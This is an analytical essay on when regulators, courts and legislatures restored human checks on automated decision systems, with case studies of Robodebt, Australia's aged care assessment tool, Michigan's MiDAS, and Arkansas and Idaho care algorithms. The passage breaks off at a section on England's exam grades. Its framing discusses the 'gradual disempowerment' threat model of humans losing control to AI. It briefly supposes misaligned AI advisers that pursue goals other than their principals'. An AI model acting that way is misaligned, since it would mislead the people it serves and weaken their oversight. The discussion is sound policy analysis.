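# Conditions under which regulators restored human checks on automation

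## What is a human check, and why might one be hard to restore?

In Australia, an aged care assessor can recommend residential care for an older person even if the government's assessment algorithm has produced a different result. But when the assessor recommends ongoing support at home, the algorithm sets the funding level and the assessor must accept it, according to internal papers of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026).

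A human check is a point at which a person can examine, stop or change what an automated system decides or does. The assessor has this power in one situation and lacks it in the other. The organization that runs the system is its deployer, whether or not it built the system. Deployers often remove human checks because they take time and the people who carry them out must be paid. After a system has harmed people, a regulator sometimes orders the deployer to restore one. "Regulator" here includes courts and legislatures as well as agencies, since any of them can give such an order. How often this happens, and under what conditions, matters to a dispute about AI, because some researchers argue that competition will make lost human control impossible to recover.

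### Kinds of human check

Checks differ in when the person acts and in what happens if the person does nothing.

- A person at the controls steers the process while it runs, as a driver does.
- Approval comes before a decision takes effect. Nothing happens until someone agrees.
- An override lets a person replace the machine's result with their own. Until they do, the machine's result stands.
- Review afterwards means that a person looks at a decision once it has taken effect, on appeal or in an audit.
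- A permit to operate lets a public authority decide whether the system may run at all.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call approval a gate and an override a switch. They distinguish the two by whether the system would have produced an effective decision without the human. An older scale of automation puts them at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think the step between these levels is a change in kind, and for present purposes they are right, because an overworked official who does nothing blocks the decision at level 5 and lets it through at level 6.

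Requiring a person to approve each decision is the strongest form of control and the slowest, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Reviewing a system's aggregate performance works at high volume but catches harm to individuals late. Baum and Laux add that periodic review corrects the system's future behaviour but doesn't change decisions already made. An individual appeal can change such a decision, though only after the person has lived with it for a while. Baum and Laux also count limits set in advance as a form of human control, provided that someone can revisit them while the system is in service. By that standard, a permit is a human check only if the authority can withdraw it.

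An escalation pathway is narrower than an override. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, defines the pathway by its triggers, named parties and response times, whereas override authority is a formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. Under an escalation pathway, a case that matches no trigger stays automated, even if the person handling it thinks the result is wrong.

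Any of these checks can be nominal, meaning that a person signs off but lacks the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, decide whether something is wrong and intervene. In a nominal check, at least one of these steps fails. This can happen without anyone making it a policy. According to research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who supervise AI coding agents come to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) contends that formal channels for objecting can themselves give institutions the legitimacy to delegate even more.

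Whether a human check is real or nominal also has legal consequences. Since 5 February 2026, people in the UK have had a right to human intervention in significant decisions based on personal data and solely on automated processing. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Whether the right applies therefore depends largely on what counts as "meaningful" involvement.

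### What counts as a reversal

A reversal returns decisions or control from a machine to people, either because a regulator orders it or because the deployer acts under pressure from one. Abandoning a system does not always count. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithmic systems that critics wanted gone. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place where they used them, and most did so voluntarily. Some of those withdrawals do not qualify as reversals. A company that switches off a chatbot after bad press has faced no regulator, and there may be no decision for a person to take back.

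A full reversal gives people every decision of the kind the machine made, while a partial one gives them only some, such as those in a single category of case or a single city. Location matters because Johnson and colleagues found that vendors often kept selling a product elsewhere after one city cancelled its contract. They also found that most organisations that abandoned a deployed system left its past decisions in place, so even a full reversal may not help the people whose harm prompted it.

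Reversals also differ in how long they last. Some, such as moratoriums, have an end date from the start. In others, the deployer removes the check again once attention fades. It is too early to know whether a reversal from last year will last.

A repair differs from a restored human check because it changes the system, its inputs or the procedure around it but leaves the decision automated. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes how Australia's health department let assessors reopen and amend an assessment but not overrule the result. Repairs can do a lot of good, but they are poor evidence on whether control can return to people, because a deployer can fix a machine's errors without giving up any of the speed or savings that made it attractive.

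### The competitive-displacement argument

The best-known reason to expect human checks to be hard to restore comes from a January 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", later published in a conference version. In that version, *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence to AI without any sudden takeover. As machines replace human labour and thought, deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice weaken. So does a less visible form of influence, which people have because economies and states need their participation to function. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think the loss could become "effectively irreversible". The original abstract, reprinted in thezvi's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, attributes the loss to machine alternatives becoming more competitive with humans in almost every social function.

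Applied to human checks, the competitive part of the argument goes like this:

1. Machines come to do some task as well as people do, and faster or more cheaply.
2. A deployer that removes the human check from this task gains an advantage over rivals that keep it.
3. The rivals remove their own checks, or they lose users, revenue or power.
4. A regulator that orders the checks back puts its own firms, or its own state, at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Regulators therefore hold off, or they act and later give way.
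5. Meanwhile the people who could do the task retire or fall out of practice, which makes a return more expensive each year.
6. The checks do not come back.

Regulators have ordered deployers to restore human checks, and deployers have complied. These reversals contradict step 4 only if the competition described in steps 2 and 3 was present. A welfare office that a court orders to use human assessors again does not lose claimants to a rival office, so its compliance is not evidence against the argument.

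*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues more bluntly that corporate boards and other human overseers remain essential as long as humans are at least competitive at the work, including the work of monitoring. From this perspective, the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time". The argument usefully extends step 1 to checking itself, but it is too quick to treat the survival of oversight as a question of technical feasibility. A law can require a human decision even where the human is slower and more expensive, and every reversal that a regulator orders is an attempt to do that.

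Step 5 has some support on a small scale. Johnson and colleagues found stand-alone products much easier to abandon than algorithms on which other procedures depended, and when US courts ruled against systems that assessed people's eligibility for benefits, officials had to hurry to build a new process and train human assessors. *Policy myopia* extends this worry to a "reversibility threshold", past which normal institutions can no longer rebuild human capacity, but does not say where that threshold lies for any real system. Step 6 is demanding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if no realistic means of restoring human influence remain. Dependence is not enough, and neither is a temporary loss of control, such as losing a check for five years and then regaining it.

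Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, questions the pressure itself. He objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, leave out the organised resistance that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked, and assume a fairly uniform rollout across countries whose institutions differ widely. The objection is fair, but his historical examples give it limited support. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812 and farm labourers did so in the 1830s, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived. Resistance is common, but settling the dispute requires evidence of resistance that worked.

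*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, asks why the few dozen people who might control the most powerful organisations would keep competing until they lost control, if truthful AI advisers warned them that they were heading for catastrophe. The post acknowledges that the answer changes if the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals other than those of the people they serve. But it correctly identifies what to estimate, which is how strong the pressure to compete is relative to the wish to stay in charge.

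### Five conditions that might explain the reversals

If competition prevents reversals, reversals should be more common where competition is weak. They might also be more common where harm is easy to see or easy to take to court. Five conditions follow from these ideas. Each comes with a question to ask about any case, and a yes means the condition holds.

| Condition | Question |
|---|---|
| Public monopoly deployer | Does a state body run the only system of its kind, so that nobody can take its users? |
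| Identifiable victim | Can someone name a person whose harm traces to the system? |
| Court challenge | Has anyone gone to court against the use of the system? |
| Slow-moving domain | Can a person review a decision before its harm is done? |
| No foreign rivals | Could the country restore the check without handing users, sales or military advantage to a foreign firm or state? |

Where a reversal did happen, a victim or a lawsuit counts only if it came first.

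A public monopoly that deploys automation can slow down without losing anyone to a rival, so steps 2 and 3 never begin. Public bodies also owe duties that private firms often do not, such as due process. But in the sample that Johnson and colleagues studied, consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments and other organisations used on people who might not know an algorithm existed. Customers who notice a problem can complain and leave, while people who depend on a state monopoly can only complain, once they have found out.

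Harm is easier to discover when it has an identifiable victim. Journalists can report on a named person's case and lawyers can represent them, and Johnson and colleagues describe media coverage as often a turning point. When a system makes millions of people slightly worse off, the total harm may be larger, yet no one may be able to show what the system did to them.

Courts can compel a deployer that refuses to act, but they are slow and expensive. All the abandonments in the sample that came through executive or judicial enforcement took significantly longer than the others, often several years. One legal team in Idaho spent more than $40,000 in expert costs and 2,000 attorney hours to reach a settlement.

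In a slow-moving domain, a human check takes away little of the automation's value. A benefits decision that waits two days for an official is still usable. Baum and Laux use the opposite case, emergency braking, to show where live correction stops making sense, because the car brakes before anyone could intervene and people can only adjust the thresholds beforehand. In a fast domain, regulators can't use approval or override, so they have to work with permits, advance limits and review afterwards.

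The absence of foreign rivals matters for step 4 because a national regulator can usually bind only the firms in its own market. When it binds all of them at once, none can gain an advantage over the others by dropping the check.

These conditions tend to occur together. For example, a state monopoly rarely has foreign rivals, and a court challenge usually starts with an identifiable victim. If most known reversals meet four or five of the conditions, it will be hard to tell which ones caused the reversals.

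### Necessary, sufficient, or only helpful

A condition can "matter" in several ways. It is necessary if no reversal happens without it, so a single reversal without it refutes the claim that it is necessary. It is sufficient if a reversal always follows, so a single system that met the condition and kept running without the check refutes the claim that it is sufficient. Conditions can also be sufficient together when none is sufficient alone.

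A weaker claim is that a condition makes reversal more likely. No single case can refute this. Testing it requires counting reversals and non-reversals, both where the condition holds and where it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 18 of 20 known reversals had an identifiable victim, and that 180 other systems with identifiable victims and 20 without were never reversed. The rate of reversal is then 18 in 198 with a victim and 2 in 22 without. Both are 1 in 11, so having an identifiable victim made no difference, even though most reversals had one. Lists of cases seldom include systems like the 180, because a harmful system that keeps running attracts less notice than one that a court shuts down.

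According to the strong form of the competitive-displacement argument, regulators restore human checks, and keep them restored, only where the deployer has no serious rival at home or abroad. A lasting restoration among firms that compete hard with each other and with foreign firms would therefore be stronger evidence against the argument than any number of restorations at welfare offices, which have no such rivals.

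## Is it easier to restore a check when the state runs the system?

If competition stops human checks from returning, they should return most easily where the state runs the only system. Two Australian systems allow a test of this. The federal government gave up Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme, after a court case in 2019 and refunded what it had collected. But it has refused to let people overrule the results of the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets funding for aged care. The Senate voted for that change in 2026, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended something similar. The government would not have lost users by giving way in either case, so competition doesn't explain why it gave way only on Robodebt.

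### How Robodebt produced false debts

The Department of Human Services, later renamed Services Australia, began Robodebt in 2015 to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Before the department automated the work in 2016, a compliance officer investigated suspicious cases and could ask employers for payroll records. Automation removed this check, and recipients had to find the records themselves.

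Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. Robodebt spread the total evenly across fortnights, in the simplest case by dividing it by 26. If the average was higher than the earnings a person had declared, they were sent a request to explain the difference. When someone did not reply, or no longer had payslips from years before, the system calculated a debt from the average.

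A made-up example with simplified rules shows what went wrong. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives 13 × $500 = $6,500. She then takes a job at $2,000 a fortnight and leaves the benefit. Her earnings for the year come to $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. At that income, her benefit would have been:

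$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing. A man who earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight all year, claimed the benefit for 13 fortnights and declared no earnings would actually owe $5,850.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
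| Earnings per fortnight while on the benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| True debt | $0 | $5,850 |
| Debt according to averaging | $5,850 | $5,850 |

The annual figure is the same for both of them, so no formula that starts from it can tell them apart. Better programming would not have solved the problem, because someone had to look at the payslips. Averaging was most dangerous for people who moved in and out of work, the same people unemployment benefits are for.

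### How the scheme ended

In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported problems with the scheme's fairness, transparency and usability, according to a later summary by the Ombudsman's office, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021). The Ombudsman can only make recommendations, and the scheme continued. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions, also cancelled some debts based on averaged income. The department did not appeal. Each ruling applied only to the case at hand, so the department could keep averaging everyone else's income.

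The government could not treat the Federal Court that way. In *Amato v Commonwealth*, the court declared on 27 November 2019 that averaged income was not enough to establish the debt the government had claimed from Deanna Amato. The government consented to the declaration. Eight days earlier, it had told staff to stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

In May 2020 the government announced refunds. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it put the unlawfully claimed debts at about A$1.76 billion, from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million more. Most of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues studied left past decisions in place when they abandoned a system, so by that standard this reversal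 was unusually thorough. It was also slow, since the automated scheme had run for more than three years before the court ruled.

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that the welfare policy department had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method did not fit existing legislation. The government could have asked Parliament to change the law but went ahead without doing so.

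### The aged care tool

The Integrated Assessment Tool determines what people will get rather than what they must repay. An assessor visits or phones an older person and records answers about their health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding classification. For Support at Home, the programme that pays for care in people's own homes, another algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. The national audit office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the classification algorithm as rules-based. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, is therefore probably right to insist that the system contains no artificial intelligence, but that does not settle whether a person or an algorithm makes the final decision.

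Early guidance from the health department promised assessors an override. The government decided to remove it in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to Senate hearing evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The timing suggests that cost played a part but does not prove it. Emails in the Department of Health's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that officials were still settling "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025. On 1 November the tool became mandatory, and assessors could no longer change its classification.

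Complaints rose quickly. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 requests for review since that date, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. If all 989 had arrived by early June, the monthly rate was about ten times the old one. By then the department had finalised 606. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. That leaves 65 finalised requests unexplained.

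The department changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions that it either affirmed or changed. That share is high, but people who ask for a review are likely to have better grounds than most, and some frail people with equally good grounds will never ask. Rae expects about half a million assessments this year, so the requests cover well under 1 per cent of them. The tool's error rate can't be worked out from either percentage. A changed decision also doesn't necessarily mean that a person overruled the algorithm, which may have run again on corrected answers.

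On 9 February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, made an early comparison with Robodebt when she asked Rae whether the reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, made the same comparison. On 3 June the government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which can progress very fast, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. The pathway helped these patients but did not change the general rule.

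Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, proposed changing the rule so that qualified assessors could vary a result they judged clinically wrong. Her bill would also have given anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm had made a mistake. The Greens, the independent senator David Pocock and Ruston's Liberal colleagues brought the bill forward, and the Senate passed it in July 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026). Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* notes that the governing Labor party voted against the bill and had enough votes to block it in the House of Representatives.

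Rae had conceded only a review of decisions in extenuating circumstances, but Brown's article opens by saying that humans will be allowed to overrule the tool. Anyone who collected reversals from headlines would have counted Rae's concession as a full reversal.

On 26 October 2026 the Ombudsman published a report on the tool. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that current law gave assessors no authority to replace its decisions. The Ombudsman also found that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to give people a way to seek review, explanations in plain language and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.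 A Labor government had set up the royal commission in 2022.

The Ombudsman asked for legislation to let assessment delegates, who make the formal decisions, override a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests and substitute their own. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to anything. The government accepted six of the report's ten recommendations, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). Rae said the department had accepted the others "at least in principle", which is hard to reconcile with its response on the override.

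Parliament has instead legislated an escalation pathway, due to start on 11 January 2027, for people whose conditions are too complex for the tool to assess properly. If an assessor advises that the tool is unsuitable and a delegate in the department accepts the advice, the case moves to what Rae calls "an alternate clinically informed approach". Rae rightly says that escalation and override are "importantly different". The assessor has to persuade an official, and can do so only by arguing that the case is too complex for the tool. Someone with a common condition and a wrong result may have no remedy. If delegates accept the advice often, the pathway will amount to a partial reversal. This is hard to predict, because the department could not tell the Senate hearing how often delegates had challenged the tool's results.

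### The case for leaving the algorithm in charge

The government's best argument is consistency. Aged care funding is limited, and the department describes standardisation as a way to share it fairly. With an override, two people with the same needs can get different budgets because they saw different assessors. An assessor who is generous to one client may also lengthen another's wait. Neither she nor her employer bears the cost, since outside organisations carry out the assessments under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion.

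These are good reasons to limit an override, for instance by requiring written reasons and auditing the assessors who use it most, but weaker reasons to have none. The Ombudsman's version already restricts the grounds and gives the power to delegates. Without an override, an assessor who thinks a result is wrong can still influence it through the answers she enters. Some assessors may adjust their answers until the tool produces the funding they think is right, while others won't. If so, the inconsistency would return and be harder to audit.

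Rae also says that the new system is faster, with a median wait for an assessment of under a month, down from "as long as 10 months" before. This compares a typical wait with an extreme one, so the audit office's figures make a better baseline. In October 2025, just before the tool became mandatory, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Waits seem to have fallen, but a few very long ones can pull an average well above the median, so even this comparison probably overstates the improvement.

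Removing the override is also unlikely to have caused the improvement. A person still conducts every assessment, and letting that person, or a delegate, override some of the results at the end would add little time. A person who collects the answers but cannot change the result is not a human check on it, although Rae cites that person's involvement to argue that there has "always been human oversight".

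His position is stronger on accuracy, because nobody has shown that assessors would do better. EconoTimes notes that the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among the settings that too often accelerate older people's decline, but it also lists long waits, higher prices and the structure of co-payments, so the tool's share of the harm is unknown. The Greens go further and cite a *Four Corners* television investigation as having revealed that the government designed the tool to under-assess need, but they co-sponsored the override bill, so they are not neutral.

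The evidence that the tool is accurate is thin too. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the assessment questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Evidence at a Senate hearing showed that nobody had trialled the algorithm itself before the rollout. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. The government has also commissioned an independent review, due to report in the first half of 2027. So far, nobody has proved that the tool makes clinical errors, mostly because no outsider has been able to look for them.

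### Did the law make the difference?

Robodebt was unlawful because the law required a real debt, and averaged income could not prove one. In aged care, the law gives assessors no power to replace the tool's result, so an assessor who did so would be acting unlawfully. A court can hold a government to its own statute, but it has much less basis to intervene when the statute already authorises what the government wants to do. A challenger would probably have to attack the rules themselves or find an error in how officials applied them to one person.

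A third Australian system supports this explanation. The Targeted Compliance Framework requires job seekers to complete set activities in return for benefits and penalises those who do not. In 2022 Parliament gave human decision-makers more discretion over whether to cut off a payment, but the computer system was never updated to include this step, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. Between April 2022 and July 2024 it automatically cancelled the payments of 964 people, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). Another 45 people lost their payments through automated cancellations under a separate provision. The government paused these cancellations in September 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

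The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) records that both agencies accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations. A year later the same office, which still had no power to compel anyone, got a very different response on the aged care override. It had asked the agencies in the benefits case to obey an existing law, whereas in aged care it asked the government to write a new one. The cancellations also show that legislation is not always enough, because Parliament had put a human check into the law and the system ran without it for more than two years.

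Three cases are too few to answer the question, and at least two other explanations fit them. The first is time, since the aged care tool has been mandatory for just over a year. When Robodebt had been automated for that long, it was also still running, even after an unfavourable Ombudsman's report, and the government had not legislated anything like an escalation pathway. Compared at the same age, the government running the aged care tool looks more responsive than the one that ran Robodebt.

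The harms also differ in how easy they are to prove. A few payslips could show that a Robodebt debt was false. To show that an older person's classification is too low, somebody has to judge how much care the person needs, and competent assessors may disagree about that. Even with a favourable law, a lawsuit over aged care would have been harder to win than one over Robodebt.

The legal explanation still seems the best of the three, since it also accounts for the benefit cancellations, but it is less reassuring than it first appears. Robodebt was unlawful because the government used averaging without Parliament's authority. Had Parliament authorised averaging in 2015, the scheme would have produced the same false debts, and Amato would have had a much weaker case. A government could respond by restoring a proper check on its decisions, or by getting legal authority for its next system before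 it starts.

How easily a check can be restored also depends on which side has to change the law. Under Robodebt, existing law favoured the recipients. The government would have needed both houses of Parliament to authorise averaging, and a Senate majority could have stopped the bill. In aged care, existing law favours the algorithm, so critics need a majority in both houses, not just the Senate, to bring back an override.

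The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for Australians with disabilities, may follow aged care in automating decisions, as the government plans to have a computer generate participants' support budgets. Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, argues that removing humans from the process will damage people's lives. A wider bill to change the scheme was before the Senate in mid-August 2026, and SBS News (2026), in *NDIS reforms set to become law*, expected it to pass that week with the support of the Coalition, the opposition alliance that includes the Liberals. The bill largely kept cuts from the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. A month earlier, the Liberals had voted to restore human judgement in aged care. A senator can consistently favour both savings and human checks, but the majority for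 an override in aged care may not reappear for disability budgets.

### Why a monopoly cuts both ways

The Australian cases support part of the competitive-displacement argument. When the government stopped averaging incomes, it lost money and suffered a long public embarrassment, but nobody else took over its claimants and no other country gained.

But unlike a firm's customers, recipients who were angry about a false debt could not leave, and the government had its own reasons to keep the automated system. Every false debt that someone paid brought in revenue. In aged care, an override that assessors used mainly to raise classifications would cost money every year, or lengthen the queue if the budget stayed fixed.

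Private insurers also save money by refusing claims, but an insurer does not usually write the law on what it owes or control a majority in the chamber that would have to change that law. In aged care, the department runs the tool and finalises requests to review its decisions, while the government that pays for the care was able to block the override bill. A monopoly deployer can therefore have the means to restore a human check but little reason to do so, unless someone outside the government can force it. The Senate could not do so alone, and the Ombudsman could only make recommendations. The Federal Court could, but only after someone with a false debt brought a case.

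## What part did identifiable victims and courts play?

Lawsuits by victims may help people regain control of automated decisions, but court rulings were not always enough, or always needed. Robodebt ended after a woman with a false debt went to court. Judges ruled against the public systems in Arkansas and Idaho, but neither ruling put a person back in charge of the decision. In Michigan and England, people took the decisions back before any court had ruled on the system.

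### Michigan's fraud accusations

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide most of its fraud cases without human involvement. The system reviewed cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. It sent people questionnaires, often to online accounts they had stopped checking, and treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Accused people had 30 days to contest the finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages and tax refunds. The state's auditor found that many people had never received notice and that only 8 per cent of the findings survived an appeal, Michigan Public (2016) reported.

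The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93 per cent error rate, comes from the first cases that the agency re-examined. Of those 22,427 accusations, 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency counted 53,633 accusations in total at that point. Its full review covered 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people who had not appealed, and it reversed 85 per cent of those that the computer had decided, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases, to refund $21M* reports about 44,000 reversals overall, so the rate for the remaining cases can be calculated by subtraction.

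| Cases re-examined | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, by late 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases with some staff involvement | 22,589 | about 44% |
| Full review | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93 per cent figure is correct for the first batch but too high for the system as a whole. The third row, which matters more for human checks, shows that accusations staff had helped to make were wrong about half as often as the computer's, which is still very often. The agency did not assign cases at random, so the staff may simply have had easier ones. About halfway through its review of these cases, the agency traced 72 per cent of the reversals to wages that it had averaged over a quarter (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Robodebt had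 the same flaw, and in Michigan staff involvement did not remove it.

Several claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. In August, 22 months after the automated decisions began, the agency started requiring trained staff to decide every fraud case and to contact the claimant or employer when they needed more information. No judge had ordered this. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency described its settlement of the suit as reflecting changes it had already made. The timing suggests that the suit helped, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the growing number of accusations that failed on appeal.

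The legislature wrote the new practice into law in December 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan made this full reversal despite a financial reason not to. Penalties and interest had raised a state fund from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and legislators had just taken $10 million of it to help balance the budget. The agency later refunded $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

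### Arkansas's care hours

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled person would get with tasks such as washing and dressing. The Department of Human Services then replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by diagnosis and by their answers to questions about their needs. The maximum for most people was now below 40 hours a week, whereas younger recipients had previously been able to get up to 56.

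About 4,000 of the programme's 8,000 recipients lost hours of care, with cuts of 20 to 50 per cent, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer for the recipients. Some people lay in their own waste or developed bed sores because nobody was there to turn them.

Seven recipients sued the Arkansas Department of Human Services in January 2017. Within two weeks, a judge stopped the department from reassessing those seven and reducing their hours. The state's supreme court upheld the order that November, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Other recipients waited until May 2018, when the judge barred the algorithm across the state on procedural grounds. The department's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*. The ban would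 therefore end once the department adopted the rule properly.

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the seven, said that nurses could go back to deciding in the meantime. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, disagreed. One of its officials wrote that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. The state could hardly ignore the agency, since federal money covered about 70 per cent of the cost. Legal Aid replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm and that nurses had used discretion alongside an electronic tool before 2016. The obstacle to a human check in this case was a regulator rather than competition.

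By October 2018 almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 people were overdue for a reassessment. The department held five public hearings and adopted the rule again. On 8 October the judge allowed it to use the same algorithm, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt-of-court order*. In January 2019, three years after introducing the algorithm, the department replaced it with a different method and a new assessment tool. Johnson and colleagues count the algorithm as abandoned after a court invalidated it, which is accurate about the software but leaves out the algorithm's return. No court had ordered the department to let nurses make the decision again.

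### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho sets an annual budget for each adult with a developmental disability who receives Medicaid care outside an institution. An assessor records the person's needs, and a spreadsheet converts the answers into dollars. For one woman, the spreadsheet started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and continued through the other answers.

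Many budgets then fell without explanation. Christie Mathwig, who needed help around the clock, lost 21 per cent of her budget, and a man named in court as Matthew S. had his cut from $52,000 to $34,000. Their lawyer recalls asking the state how it had calculated the figures and being told that the method was a trade secret (Eppink, 2023, *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*).

Eppink helped a group of recipients sue in 2012. The court soon blocked the cuts but did not rule on the formula until 2016. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. The department had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 to build the formula. Staff estimated that it gave too little to as many as 10 or 15 per cent of participants, but nobody had checked the actual number.

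The department had once had a human check. Staff used to reconsider the calculated budgets, and they raised 62 per cent of those they reconsidered, but the department had abolished the process. The judge treated the 62 per cent as evidence against the formula. He did not order the department to bring reconsideration back. Instead he required four plans, which had to:

- let people see their assessment booklet and use it in an appeal
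- find everyone a suitable representative before the department confirmed a cut
- define the "health and safety" grounds for a higher budget
- improve the formula and test it regularly

These are mostly repairs. They make an appeal more useful, but a formula still produces the budget.

The repairs are still incomplete. The department promised a new budget tool, with a target date of 2019, and later missed a court deadline of June 2022. It had chosen an assessment whose publisher refused to let participants see the manual. After the court ruled for the participants, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again with a different tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found the department in contempt in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025). The department was still looking for a replacement in January 2026, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential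 Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

During the contempt proceedings, the plaintiffs asked the judge to make the department largely stop using the formula until a new tool was ready. Each person's budget would equal the cost of the services that department staff approved in their annual plan, and the formula would apply only to people who asked for it. The department warned of higher costs and waiting lists, and doubted that legislators would approve the change. The judge refused the request. He agreed that the change would delay the permanent solution, and remarked that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise this kind of settlement.

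The plaintiffs still gained a great deal. Each person keeps their highest budget since July 2011 while the work continues, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs' lawyers worked more than 2,000 hours to reach the settlement, and the court ordered the state to pay about $400,000 in fees in 2016 and another $115,380 later. A winning legal team can therefore recover much of its costs, but this one worked for four years before the first award, which may be longer than a small legal aid office can wait.

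### England's exam grades

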